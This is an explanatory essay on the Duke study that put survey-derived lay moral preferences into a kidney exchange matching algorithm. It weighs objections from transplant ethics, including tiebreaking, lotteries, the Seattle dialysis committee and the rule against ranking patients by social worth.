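# Objections to encoding lay moral preferences in medical allocation algorithms

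## What did the Duke kidney study ask people, and what did it do with the answers?

Medical allocation algorithms are computer programs that help decide which patients receive a treatment when there isn't enough for everyone. Some researchers want these programs to reflect lay moral preferences, meaning the judgments of people without special training about which patients doctors should treat first. Researchers at Duke University and the University of Maryland worked through a full example between 2016 and 2020. They surveyed ordinary people on who should get a kidney, turned the answers into scores, and put the scores into a program that matches patients with donors.

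*Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the work. Freedman and colleagues presented a shorter version under the same title at the 2018 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The project began as Freedman's Duke undergraduate thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), whose appendices contain the exact survey questions and the raw counts of the answers.

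### Scarce kidneys and two ways of allocating them

About 94,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney at any time, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). Surgeons there performed 27,573 kidney transplants in 2025, 21,052 with kidneys from deceased donors and 6,521 with kidneys from living donors, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit contractor to the national transplant system. Lentine, Smith and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that a record 49,249 adults joined the waiting list in 2024. That year, 3,743 candidates died while on the list, and another 4,901 left it because they had become too sick for a transplant.

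Patients can survive on dialysis, in which a machine does the work of the kidneys, but a transplant is usually better for them. A kidney from a living donor tends to last longer than one from a deceased donor. Among recipients aged 65 or over, Lentine and colleagues report five-year graft survival of 79.8% with living donors and 66.1% with deceased donors.

Patients get kidneys from deceased donors through a waiting list. For each organ, a national computer system ranks possible recipients by priority, and if one hospital declines the organ, the offer moves to the next candidate, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). A patient's place on the list for a kidney depends mainly on how long their own kidneys have been failing. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes these rules under federal law.

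Kidney exchange is a separate system. Many patients know someone who would give them a kidney but whose blood or tissue type rules it out. An exchange lets these patients swap donors. For example, if Ann's brother can give to Ben and Ben's wife can give to Ann, each donor gives to the other's patient. Three or four pairs can also swap in a ring. Exchanges keep rings short because all the operations have to take place at about the same time; otherwise a donor could back out once his own patient had received a kidney. Exchanges can also form chains, in which a volunteer with no patient of her own gives to a stranger, whose donor then gives to the next patient. The OPTN said in 2023 that it had run a national exchange since 2010, and hospitals and other organisations run exchanges too.

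When an organ becomes available for the waiting list, someone has to decide which patient gets it. In an exchange, each patient brings a willing donor, and the decision is which set of swaps to carry out. A donor can give only one kidney, so most possible swaps exclude others, and the number of combinations grows very fast with the number of pairs. Once rings of three are possible, finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Exchanges therefore use integer programming. The software assigns a yes-or-no variable to each possible ring or chain and searches for the combination with the highest total value in which no pair appears twice.

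Calculating "total value" requires someone to decide what each transplant is worth. If every transplant counts as 1, the software looks for the most transplants. Most working exchanges use unequal weights set by committees. *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* (Woodbury and Stewart, 2015), a proposal that the OPTN's Kidney Transplantation Committee put out for public comment, explains the American system, in which each possible match earns "priority points" and the software selects the set of exchanges with the highest point total. Under the table that took effect in 2019, in OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019), every match starts with 100 points. It earns another 100 if the patient registered before turning 18, 150 if the patient once donated an organ, and 2,000 if the patient's antibodies react against practically every donor.

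Most of these points compensate for bad biological luck, but the points for children and past donors express a view about who ought to come first. Freedman and colleagues object that committees set such weights ad hoc and often opaquely. This is a little unfair to the OPTN, whose staff re-ran 136 past match runs under 24 alternative point schemes before the 2015 revision. Those simulations could show who would get matched under each scheme, but not how much a child's priority should weigh against a past donor's, and the committee left the points for both unchanged. The Duke group wanted a more systematic source for the moral part of the weights, so it turned to the public.

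### Which attributes ought to count?

The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.85 each. Participants read a short description of a kidney waiting list and imagined a country writing a policy for it. They named at least four factors that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and at least four that it morally ought not to, and gave a reason for each. They answered in their own words because the researchers did not want to influence their answers by suggesting factors.

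Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They excluded off-topic answers and factors that the existing algorithm already handled, such as medical compatibility. From the rest, they kept the eight categories that more people had named as relevant than as irrelevant. The authors also rely on this rule as a partial safeguard against prejudice.

| Category | What it covers | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
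|---|---|---|---|
| Age | How old the patient is | 80 | 10 |
| Health, behavioural | Diet, exercise, drinking, drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Health, general | Illness outside the patient's control and unrelated to the kidneys | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | Children or others who rely on the patient | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | Whether the patient has one | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | Length and quality of life after the transplant | 8 | 1 |
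| Societal contribution | What the patient has done for society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | State of mind and readiness for surgery and recovery | 6 | 0 |

Age has the highest count, but Freedman and colleagues concede that the instructions probably raised it by using age as the example of a possible factor in both halves of the questionnaire. The low counts further down the table are also ambiguous, because an open question records what comes to mind, not what people would accept if asked directly. Freedman and colleagues make this point about criminal record, which 30 participants might have endorsed if asked directly, though only a few thought of it when the subject was health policy. The table is therefore decent evidence of what people think of first, but weak evidence that few of them would want a criminal record or a contribution to society to count.

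Participants mentioned dependents only 23 times, but 18 of those mentions favoured giving priority to patients who had them. The researchers carried only the top three categories into the next survey because support fell sharply from the third (44 mentions in favour) to the fourth, dependents (18). The survey that produced the scores therefore had no question about dependents, and the scores don't measure participants' views on them. The group included dependents again in its later studies.

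### Eight imaginary patients

For the second survey, the researchers reduced each of the three remaining categories to one attribute with two values. Age became 30 or 70. Behavioural health became one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, both "prior to diagnosis", because patients who drink after diagnosis lose their place on the list. General health became either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. Freedman explains that the younger patient was 30 rather than 20 because a heavy drinker of 20 would also have been breaking American law, and participants might have reacted to that.

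Three attributes with two values each give eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 Mechanical Turk participants, who received $1.00 each, judged all 28 pairs in random order. They read that a kidney had just become available and that their job was to decide which of two patients on the list should have it. Both patients had joined the list at the same time, came from the same neighbourhood and were compatible with the kidney. Participants had to choose one patient and could not declare a tie or ask for a coin toss, so someone who thought drinking should make no difference could not express that view when the patients differed only in drinking.

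The participants ranged in age from 19 to 70 and in politics from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, but they were not representative of the country. Almost half were between 26 and 35, and almost three-quarters were white.

The results appear below, along with the score that the researchers went on to compute for each profile.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other illness | How often participants chose the profile | Bradley-Terry score |
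|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 23.7% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

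(The published papers give 23.6% for the seventh profile; the raw counts in the thesis come to 23.7%.)

These percentages average over seven different opponents. The raw counts show that participants were close to unanimous when two patients differed in only one attribute. When the patients differed only in drinking, between 93% and 97% of participants chose the lighter drinker. When they differed only in age, between 92% and 95% chose the younger patient. When they differed only in history of cancer, between 89% and 91% chose the healthier patient.

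Participants were divided when each patient had an advantage on a different attribute. When the choice was between a 30-year-old who drank heavily and a 70-year-old who hardly drank, both otherwise healthy, 180 people chose the younger patient and 109 the older. When both patients were 30, 201 people chose a light drinker with cancer in remission and 88 chose a heavy drinker with no other illness. On the whole, age counted for more than drinking, and drinking for more than the cancer. The study used five drinks a day to represent unhealthy habits in general, from diet to drug use. Freedman and colleagues warn against generalizing far from these results, because a different bad habit or a more dangerous illness might have changed them.

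### From choices to scores

The 289 participants made 8,092 choices between them, and the matching software needed one number per profile. To get it, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for contests between two players at a time, such as chess games. The model gives each player *i* a positive score *p*ᵢ and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* is *i*'s share of the two scores:

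P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Here the players are the patient profiles, and a profile "wins" when a participant gives it the kidney. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the method with three imaginary patients and 100 judges for each pair. Patient *a* beats *b* 63 times and *c* 72 times, and *b* beats *c* 58 times. Because only the ratios between scores matter, Freedman and colleagues can choose any value for one score, and they set *a* at 1.00. The best fit for the others is then 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*. The predicted chance that a judge picks *a* over *b* is 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.57), or about 0.64, compared with an observed share of 0.63. For *a* over *c*, the prediction is 0.71 and the observed share is 0.72. For *b* over *c*, they are 0.59 and 0.58. The predictions are close but not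 exact because the model has only two free scores to fit three observed shares.

The fit is more constrained with the survey data, where seven free scores have to account for the results of 28 pairs. The scores in the table above come from this procedure, with the most popular profile fixed at 1. Every profile was compared with every other equally often, so the scores must rank the profiles in the same order as the percentages do. The researchers also checked whether the order of the patients on the screen affected the scores. Half of the participants saw each pair in reverse order, and scores computed separately from the two halves differed by no more than 0.016.

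For one pair of patients, the scores predict the wrong majority. A healthy 70-year-old light drinker has a score of 0.070, and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission has 0.036, so the model predicts that about 66% of people would choose the older patient. Only 138 of the 289 participants (48%) did. The older patient has the higher score because of votes in other pairings. For example, the older patient won 109 votes against the healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker, while the younger patient with cancer won only 33. The direct vote was too close to support a strong conclusion, but a program that uses these scores will choose the older patient every time, even though participants were almost evenly split and slightly favored the younger one.

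The ratio between two profiles' scores reflects how consistently participants preferred one to the other, not how much more moral value it has. The top profile's score is more than four times the second's, but the authors deny that saving the first patient is four times as important. If a survey compared only two patients and every participant slightly preferred the same one, the fitted ratio between the two patients' scores would grow without limit. This flaw may do little harm in practice, because in the authors' simulations the order of the scores mattered much more than their size.

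### From scores to matches

The researchers confined the scores to tie-breaking. Their program runs in two steps. It first treats all patients alike and finds the largest number of patients that any permissible set of swaps can serve; call that number *Q*. It then searches again, this time for the set with the highest sum of patient scores, under the condition that the set must serve at least *Q* patients. In symbols, with *x*꜀ equal to 1 if the program selects ring or chain *c* and 0 if it does not, |*c*| for the number of pairs in *c*, and *w*ᵥ for the score of the patient in pair *v*, the second step is:

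maximise Σ꜀ (Σ *w*ᵥ over the pairs *v* in *c*) · *x*꜀

subject to Σ꜀ |*c*| · *x*꜀ ≥ *Q*, and with no pair in more than one selected ring or chain.

Suppose that an exchange contains one patient of blood type A with a type B donor, and two patients of type B with type A donors. The first pair can swap with either of the other two but not with both, so one type B patient will go without. An ordinary program picks between them arbitrarily, depending on how it was coded, while the revised program picks the one with the higher score. The revised program will not give up a three-way swap for a two-way swap to reach a favoured patient. The stated reason is that participants only ever chose between one patient and another, and never between two patients and three.

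This is more restrained than the OPTN's practice, which adds the points directly to the total that the software maximises. A two-way swap that includes one extremely hard-to-match patient can therefore outscore a three-way swap among patients who are easier to match.

Even tie-breaking goes somewhat beyond what people answered. Two sets of swaps can serve the same number of patients but differ in more than one of them. For example, one set might serve a patient with the top-scoring profile and a patient with the bottom-scoring one, while another serves two patients with the second profile, young light drinkers with cancer in remission. The scores add up to 1.003 for the first set and 0.472 for the second, so the program takes the first. No participant compared two patients with two others, and adding the scores treats them as amounts of value, which the authors say they are not.

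A larger gap between the questions and their use is that participants answered questions about waiting-list allocation, but the researchers applied the answers to kidney exchange. Participants read that people go on the waiting list when they have no compatible friend or relative willing to donate, and that a single kidney had become available. In kidney exchange, every patient has a willing donor, and the kidneys come from those donors.

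The difference could matter morally. A kidney on the waiting list comes from outside, and neither candidate has done anything to produce it. In an exchange, each patient brings a kidney that will help somebody else, and one might think that people who contribute on equal terms have an equal claim, regardless of how much they used to drink. Passing over a patient also means passing over that patient's donor, who was willing to have surgery to help a stranger. But when two patients compete for one place in a swap, as in the blood-type case above, the choice closely resembles the one in the survey. Participants might have given the same answers about an exchange, but the study did not test this, so applying their answers to exchanges rests on an assumption.

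Critics of building lay moral preferences into medical allocation raise three main objections: the public's judgments may be prejudiced, they may conflict with the rule in transplant ethics against ranking patients by social worth, and using them may bypass the experts, laws and procedures that give allocation rules their authority. Few published critics name the Duke study, which was presented only as a proof of concept, and much of the case against it is therefore inferred from arguments in transplant ethics.

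## How much would the survey weights change who gets a kidney?

How much the three objections matter depends partly on how often the scores would affect who gets a kidney. Freedman and colleagues rely on a safeguard that seems to keep the scores' influence small. The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose among sets of swaps that reach that number.

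On any given day, the safeguard ensures that the scores cannot reduce the number of transplants. Combining the two searches into one shows why. Let each patient count for 1 + ε*w*, where *w* is the patient's score and ε is a small positive number. No score exceeds 1, so in a pool of *n* patients the score terms add up to at most ε*n*. If ε is smaller than 1/*n*, that total is less than 1, so favouring higher-scoring patients can never make up for losing a transplant. In a pool of 200 pairs, an ε of 0.004 is small enough. *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation* (2017) proves guarantees of this kind for the weights in paired donation, but leaves the choice of weights to the judgment and values of the transplant community.

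### Five simulated years

Over a longer period there is no such guarantee. Patients who get a kidney leave the pool, so the choice between two equally large sets affects who remains, and those patients might be harder to match later. Freedman and colleagues checked this by running the ordinary program and the revised one through 20 simulations of five years each. On each simulated day some pairs joined the pool, some left, and the program matched as many of the rest as it could. Each planned match went ahead with a probability of one half, because in practice many fall through when a late test shows incompatibility or a surgeon turns the organ down.

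Both programs matched about 61.7% of pairs, so the scores did not reduce the total number of transplants, but they shifted many from some patients to others. The ordinary program matched every profile at roughly the same rate. The revised program matched the top profile (30 years old, light drinker, no other illness) nearly twice as often as the bottom one (70, heavy drinker, past cancer). The three highest-scoring profiles gained substantially and the three lowest lost. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), a follow-up study with a similar simulator, reports that using the fixed scores matched almost every patient with the top profile.

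Nearly all of this shift fell on underdemanded pairs, where the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. A type O patient can take a kidney only from a type O donor, but type O donors can give to patients of any blood type, so they can usually give directly to their own patient and seldom need an exchange. An AB donor can give only to an AB patient. The pool therefore fills up with pairs whose patient needs a type O kidney or whose donor has a kidney few others can use. When six patients could take one available type O kidney, the number of transplants is often the same whoever gets it, so the scores determine who does. Pairs with easier-to-match blood types rarely had to compete, so they found matches at about the same high rate under both programs.

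Freedman and colleagues take no view on whether this result speaks for or against using the scores. It does show that the scores would affect some patients more than marginally. They would hardly affect an older heavy drinker with type AB blood, but one with type O blood, who would already struggle to find a match, could lose much of his chance of getting a kidney. After losing a tie, he also stays in the pool, where he may lose the next one to a higher-scoring patient who has just joined.

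### A divided public and a fixed rule

On a poster about the project, Freedman and colleagues illustrate a tie between a healthy 70-year-old light drinker and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer, the pair whose vote the scores predict incorrectly. The scores give the older patient about a 66% chance of being preferred, but the program picks that patient in every straight tie between the two. It would do the same if the figure were 51% or 99%.

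The same thing happens where the survey did find a majority. When both patients were otherwise healthy, 62% of participants preferred the 30-year-old heavy drinker to the 70-year-old light drinker, but the program would always favor the younger patient. Freedman makes this criticism of the original method in her follow-up paper, and adds that a representative sample of Americans would probably disagree with one another even more than the survey participants did.

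One could reply that all rules work this way. A legislature that passes a speed limit by 52 votes to 48 doesn't enforce it on only 52% of drivers, and there is some fairness in treating similar patients the same way. The OPTN's priority points are also fixed, and its committee doesn't need the public's unanimous agreement. This reply defends having a fixed rule, but it gives up the more modest claim that the scores "only break ties", which suggests that they have no important effect.

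Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, argue against that claim. They discuss pandemic guidelines and liver transplants rather than the Duke study, but their argument applies there too. Some policies use a contested factor, such as age or personal responsibility, only to break ties between otherwise equal patients, in order to give it very little weight. But in a tie there is nothing to weigh against that factor, so it alone decides the outcome. Jølstad and Gustavsson ask why a factor that matters in ties should be ignored elsewhere, and why a factor too weak to count elsewhere should be strong enough to replace a lottery. They think the problem is worst where ties are common.

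The Duke researchers have a decent answer to the first question. They kept age and drinking out of the main search because participants had never compared different numbers of patients, not because they thought those factors almost worthless. Jølstad and Gustavsson consider a similar practical defence, that rough estimates do less harm if they count only in ties. They reply that this defence must still outweigh the reasons for a lottery, which leaves the second question unanswered.

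"Tie" can mean that two sets of swaps contain the same number of transplants, or that neither of two patients has a stronger moral claim to the kidney. Numerical ties are common in kidney exchange because the first search only counts transplants, but moral ties may be rare. If the 30-year-old has a stronger claim than the 70-year-old because he has more years to gain, they were never morally tied, and choosing him requires a defence of using age, which calling age a tie-breaker doesn't provide. If age gives him no stronger claim, it is hard to see why it should decide who gets the kidney.

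### When the size of a score matters

Freedman and colleagues also tested whether the scores' exact values mattered. They kept the profiles in the same order but replaced the original scores with new ones that fell in steps of 0.001, from 1 for the top profile to 0.993 for the bottom. In another 20 simulations, the proportion of patients matched in each profile was very similar under both sets of scores. Other sets of scores with the same order gave similar results. They concluded in their poster that the order of the profiles matters, but not the size of the differences between their scores.

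That is true of the totals, but the differences can still decide a single tie. In the earlier example, one set of swaps serves a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom, while the other serves two with the second profile. The first set wins easily under the original scores but loses by 1.993 to 1.998 under the evenly spaced ones. The original scores put the top profile so far ahead that one such patient and three with the bottom profile (1.008) outscore four patients with the second profile (0.945).

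The order in which the weights rank patients is enough to settle a tie between two sets that differ by one patient. It is also enough when both sets are listed from best to worst and each patient in one ranks at least as high as the patient in the same position in the other. The simulations suggest that most ties are like this, or that the exceptions cancel out. In the exceptions, though, who gets a kidney depends on the gaps between scores, which do not measure moral value.

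### Drawing lots instead

If the scores are a doubtful way to choose between equally large sets, the obvious alternative is to choose at random. An ordinary matching program breaks ties without regard to age or drinking, but it does so arbitrarily rather than randomly. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school with three free places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. The school can admit the three single children, or the twins and any one of the three. Two widely used commercial solvers chose the three single children every time, in whatever order the researchers entered the applicants, so the twins never got in. A lottery that chose the three single children 40% of the time and each of the other three combinations 20% of the time would give every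 child a 60% chance.

In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) tried a lottery over the largest sets of swaps. The lottery makes the smallest chance of getting a kidney in the pool as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Exactly equal chances are often impossible because the patients in a swap get their kidneys together or not at all. They tested the lottery on 25 pools of 200 pairs, built from the records of an American exchange. Pairs that the ordinary solver almost always left out got about a one in five chance of a kidney.

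When Chang and colleagues fed the pools in month by month, allowed only two-way swaps and kept the OPTN's priority weights, the ordinary solver matched 1,243.5 people on average and the lottery 1,243.4. The average wait fell slightly with the lottery, from 3.71 months to 3.52. Shuffling the order in which the solver received its data did about as well. An exchange could therefore adopt a lottery with almost no loss of matches, so the survey scores have to be justified on their moral merits.

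The best-known philosophical argument for lotteries comes from John Broome, who holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, develops his view and applies it to algorithms. A claim here is a duty owed to a particular person. If two patients have a claim to one kidney, giving it to the first does not fulfill the duty to the second, even if the first claim was stronger. The kidney is indivisible, but giving each patient a real chance of getting it gives each claim some recognition. Equal claims call for equal chances, and unequal claims call for a weighted lottery that gives the stronger claim better odds. Jølstad and Gustavsson also offer the simpler reason that a lottery keeps discriminatory motives out of the choice, which would appeal to anyone who suspects that the survey answers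 reflect prejudice.

In *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, Fumagalli (2021) argues that patients' claims are hardly ever exactly equal, and that when a decision-maker can identify the stronger claim, that patient should get the treatment without a lottery. He also doubts that a chance of treatment is a benefit in itself, since a patient who had a 49% chance and lost is as ill as one who had none. And he thinks weighted lotteries are very hard to set up, because someone has to turn the strength of each claim into a number.

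The dispute is sharpest in a case Fumagalli discusses, where two patients deserve chances of 51% and 49%. Supporters of lotteries think it unfair to give the second patient nothing because of so small a difference. If the split were 99 to 1, they would accept a direct award to the stronger claimant, since the weaker one would lose so little. Fumagalli replies that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, that fairness requires proportional chances. Fumagalli also objects that nobody has said where between the two cases a lottery stops being right. The second objection seems weaker, because many sound distinctions have no precise boundary, and a near-even split is about as clear a case for a lottery as there could be.

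People also dislike lotteries. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, respondents rated the fairness of eight ways of allocating ventilators, and random selection came last, with a mean of 2.4 against 5.0 for treating the patients most likely to survive. Opinions may soften, however. Several participants in *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens on the tiebreaker* rejected a lottery at first but later accepted it, mostly as a last resort. If the public is to choose the patients, it should presumably also be able to reject a lottery, but the Duke survey did not include one as an option.

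### Could the scores set the odds?

A weighted lottery seems like a natural compromise, with the odds set by the Bradley-Terry formula. The 70-year-old light drinker would get the kidney over the 30-year-old with past cancer 66% of the time instead of always. Weighted lotteries are also feasible. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* describes one that a large American health system ran for a scarce Covid-19 drug, with better odds for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

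But a lottery based on the scores would differ from Broome's, because his odds depend on the strength of each patient's claim and the scores depend on how many people preferred each patient. If everyone thought one patient's claim very slightly stronger, Broome's lottery would be close to even, but a lottery based on the scores would give the other patient almost no chance. The score-based lottery would give the bottom profile about a 0.3% chance against the top profile.

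Freedman's follow-up assumes instead that an algorithm should reflect the whole range of public opinion. Each time a pair joins the pool, her revised program randomly draws a set of weights for age, drinking and illness from a distribution fitted to the survey answers. It then uses them to value the patients who could receive that pair's donor kidney. The draws usually reflect common preferences but sometimes unusual ones, so the method works rather like a weighted lottery. It matched about 62% of patients, as did the fixed scores and the unweighted program, and its matching rate for each profile fell between the rates for those two methods.

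Freedman judged the methods by how each recipient's profile ranked, from 1 (most preferred) to 8, in the preferences drawn for that donation. The median rank was 3.24 for the new method, 3.66 for the fixed scores and 4.06 with no priorities. The test favored the new method, which chose recipients by the same preferences Freedman used to grade it. The result shows that the method works as she designed it to, but not that it treats patients more fairly.

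Whether disagreement should lead to a lottery depends on what the survey answers represent. Freedman and colleagues place their method in a tradition that treats votes as evidence about an underlying truth. On that view, a fixed rule makes sense. If most people can tell which patient has the better claim, the majority's choice is always the best guess, just as someone betting on a coin that favours heads should bet on heads every time. If the answers are instead the views of citizens who are each entitled to some influence, a rule under which the minority loses every direct tie looks much worse. For the patients on the poster, both interpretations support something close to a coin toss, because a vote of 48% to 52% is weak evidence about who has the better claim and gives neither side a mandate. Where more than 90% agreed, as they did when the patients differed only in age or only in drinking,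 the argument for a lottery has to be that the majority considered something that ought not to count.

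## Why does transplant ethics reject social worth, and does counting dependents break the rule?

Social worth is one of the factors that transplant ethics says should not count, even if many people want them to. Giving priority by social worth means favoring patients for their value to others or to society rather than for medical need or benefit. Much of the resistance to this goes back to Seattle in the early 1960s, where a small group of citizens decided which kidney patients would live.

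### The Seattle committee

Before 1960, each dialysis session required cutting into an artery or vein, so doctors could use the treatment only for short periods. Belding Scribner, a physician at the University of Washington, then devised a U-shaped tube that stayed in the patient's arm and could be used repeatedly. Patients who would have died within weeks could now go back to work, but there were hardly any machines. Alexander (1962), whose article in *Life* magazine made the story national news, reported that Seattle's new kidney centre was treating five patients at $15,000 a year each and was due to take five more by the end of the year.

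Doctors ruled out patients who were medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. To choose among the rest, the county medical society appointed a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They worked unpaid and anonymously, and knew the patients only by number. Their medical advisers told them there were no guidelines, so they made their own list of factors to weigh: age, sex, marital status, number of dependents, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, and occupation, including future potential. They also excluded anyone over 45, anyone from outside Washington state, and all children. The doctors who recommended excluding children had medical worries, but they also thought accepting a child might mean turning away a parent.

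Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places and five candidates: a housewife with two children, a chemist, an accountant, a businessman with three children and an aircraft worker with six. The committee's banker pointed out that the housewife's husband couldn't afford to move the family to Seattle. A housewife on the committee favoured the chemist and the accountant for their education, and the surgeon took the businessman's church work as a sign of character. The labour leader wanted to consider the widows' chances of remarrying, which he thought were better with three children than with six. The surgeon asked how anyone could be sure of that. The committee chose the aircraft worker and the businessman.

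Alexander remarked that a candidate would do well to father a great many children, throw away all his money, and fall ill when few other men were dying of the same disease. She also saw that the committee was using two measures of social value that could conflict, since it considered both how much a man would contribute if he lived and how great a burden his death would leave on society. The lawyer on the committee believed in principle that contribution to society should decide, but he doubted that he would rank a great symphony above the needs of a woman with six children.

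The article caused widespread revulsion. In 1968 David Sanders, a psychiatrist, and Jesse Dukeminier, a legal scholar, accused the committee of judging patients by the values of the middle-class suburbs. Their best-known line, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*, is that "the Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." Thoreau, the nineteenth-century writer, never married and lived for two years in a cabin by a pond. According to the newspaper, doctors and ethicists later found that middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of selection.

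John Darrah, the committee's minister, told the Los Angeles Times decades later that the members had never been conscious of these biases, though he thought a committee made up of such people was bound to lean that way. He had sometimes favoured patients with many children over richer men whose families would be provided for. He had also argued against barring people with criminal records, and the committee dropped the subject. The members met a patient only once, when a man they had rejected as too old came with his lawyer to plead for his life. They were so shaken that they bent the rule and accepted him.

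Seattle later raised money for more machines, and in 1972 Congress extended public funding for dialysis to nearly everyone who needed it. *Magic Moments*, a history by Northwest Kidney Centers, the organisation that grew out of the Seattle centre, notes that many historians trace modern bioethics to the controversy over the committee.

The Duke study resembles the Seattle committee in that lay people chose between patients they would never meet, based on short descriptions. Duke's first group of participants also suggested factors the committee would have recognized: dependents, contribution to society, criminal record and attitude. But the published scores use only age, drinking and one illness, and the matching program applies them by a fixed rule that pleas and well-written case reports can't change. The Seattle precedent is therefore a stronger warning about what the method could produce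 if researchers included everything the public mentioned than about the scores themselves.

### Chance or social value

At its first meeting the Seattle committee seriously discussed drawing straws, and the surgeon nearly voted for it. James Childress, a bioethicist, made the philosophical case for doing so in a 1970 article, *Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?* Under his proposal, doctors would first decide who was medically suitable, then choose among those patients by lottery or order of arrival.

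Braio, in *Understanding Triage*, divides Childress's case against social worth into practical and moral arguments. The practical ones are that a committee will bring its own prejudices, that nobody knows how to weigh a promising poet against a dentist, and that predictions of what someone will contribute are unreliable. The main moral argument is that ranking patients by usefulness reduces them to their social roles, when each has an equal right to life. Childress adds that patients trust doctors to do everything possible for them, and that this trust wouldn't survive if doctors also weighed patients' value to others. He also thinks patients can bear rejection more easily when it comes from bad luck than from a judgment that their lives are worth less.

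The Duke method partly answers the practical arguments. Asking hundreds of people makes the result depend less on which seven people are deciding, and the Bradley-Terry model gives each attribute a definite weight relative to the others. But the method doesn't answer the moral argument, because if usefulness is the wrong basis for choosing, measuring precisely how much the public cares about it doesn't make it a better one.

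Childress also borrows a device from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Childress thinks that people ignorant of their talents and social value would have to choose a lottery, since only a lottery guarantees each of them an equal opportunity. This argument works better against priority for surgeons than against priority for parents. Suppose two patients need one kidney, and one of them has two young children. Someone who might turn out to be any of these four people must choose between a lottery and a rule that favours the parent. Compared with the lottery, the rule moves half a chance of a kidney from one patient to the other, so her own chance of getting a kidney stays the same, but both children become more likely to keep a healthy parent. If she only adds up the odds, she should favour the parent.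 Rawls rejected that way of reasoning, but it isn't obvious that people in this position would insist on a lottery.

Even Childress allows an exception for someone indispensable to the community, such as a president in wartime. According to Braio, Childress's test is whether we would be willing to take the treatment away from a patient already receiving it. Few parents would qualify for the exception, since hardly anyone would disconnect a childless patient from dialysis to make room for a mother of four.

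In *Whose Life Should We Save When Technology Is Scarce?*, a newspaper article restating his position, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher writes that, all else being equal, the mother of four must take priority over a middle-aged bachelor. He proposes giving patients points for life expectancy, family role, potential contributions and past services, with medical and non-medical factors weighing equally. The patients with the most points would then enter a lottery, because he accepts that no points system is perfect. He argues, in a passage Braio quotes, that society invests a scarce resource in the patient it treats and may consider the likely return.

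Rescher's scheme first uses social judgment to make the large distinctions between patients, then decides the close calls by lot. The Duke program first maximizes the number of transplants, then uses people's judgments to break any ties. Rescher, like Childress, would have drawn lots at that second step.

Marc Basson, a stricter utilitarian, wanted a standing committee to estimate each patient's social utility. As Braio describes his view, the committee should hear experts and correct for public prejudice, rather than simply adopt what citizens want at a given moment. So even the strongest supporter of social worth in this debate would not have taken his weights directly from a survey.

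### The rule today

The medical profession's position is closer to Childress's. *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, calls for allocation policies based on urgency, the likelihood and duration of benefit, the change in quality of life and, in limited cases, the amount of resources a patient will need. It rules out social worth, the patient's contribution to the illness and other non-medical characteristics.

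The 1993 background report gives several reasons for rejecting social worth. In a society with many different values, any one definition of social contribution is suspect and tends to reflect the preferences of whoever is choosing. Judgments about the worth of groups ignore the differences among their members. Above all, medicine should concentrate on the welfare of the individual patient, and the public would lose confidence in doctors who weighed broad social benefit instead. The report counts priority for people with dependents as a form of social worth, along with priority for high earners and artists.

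Those reasons have unequal force against counting dependents. People disagree about the value of a painter, but few think it unimportant whether a small child loses a parent, and establishing that a particular patient has a six-year-old requires no generalisation about groups. The case against counting dependents therefore rests mainly on the argument that medicine serves the patient, which is strongest at the bedside. The AMA distinguishes the doctor, who must advocate for her own patient, from the bodies and formulas used to choose between patients. A matching program isn't any patient's doctor, so the argument applies to it less strongly. But the program still needs public trust, and a patient with no family might well trust it less if he knew that it counted children.

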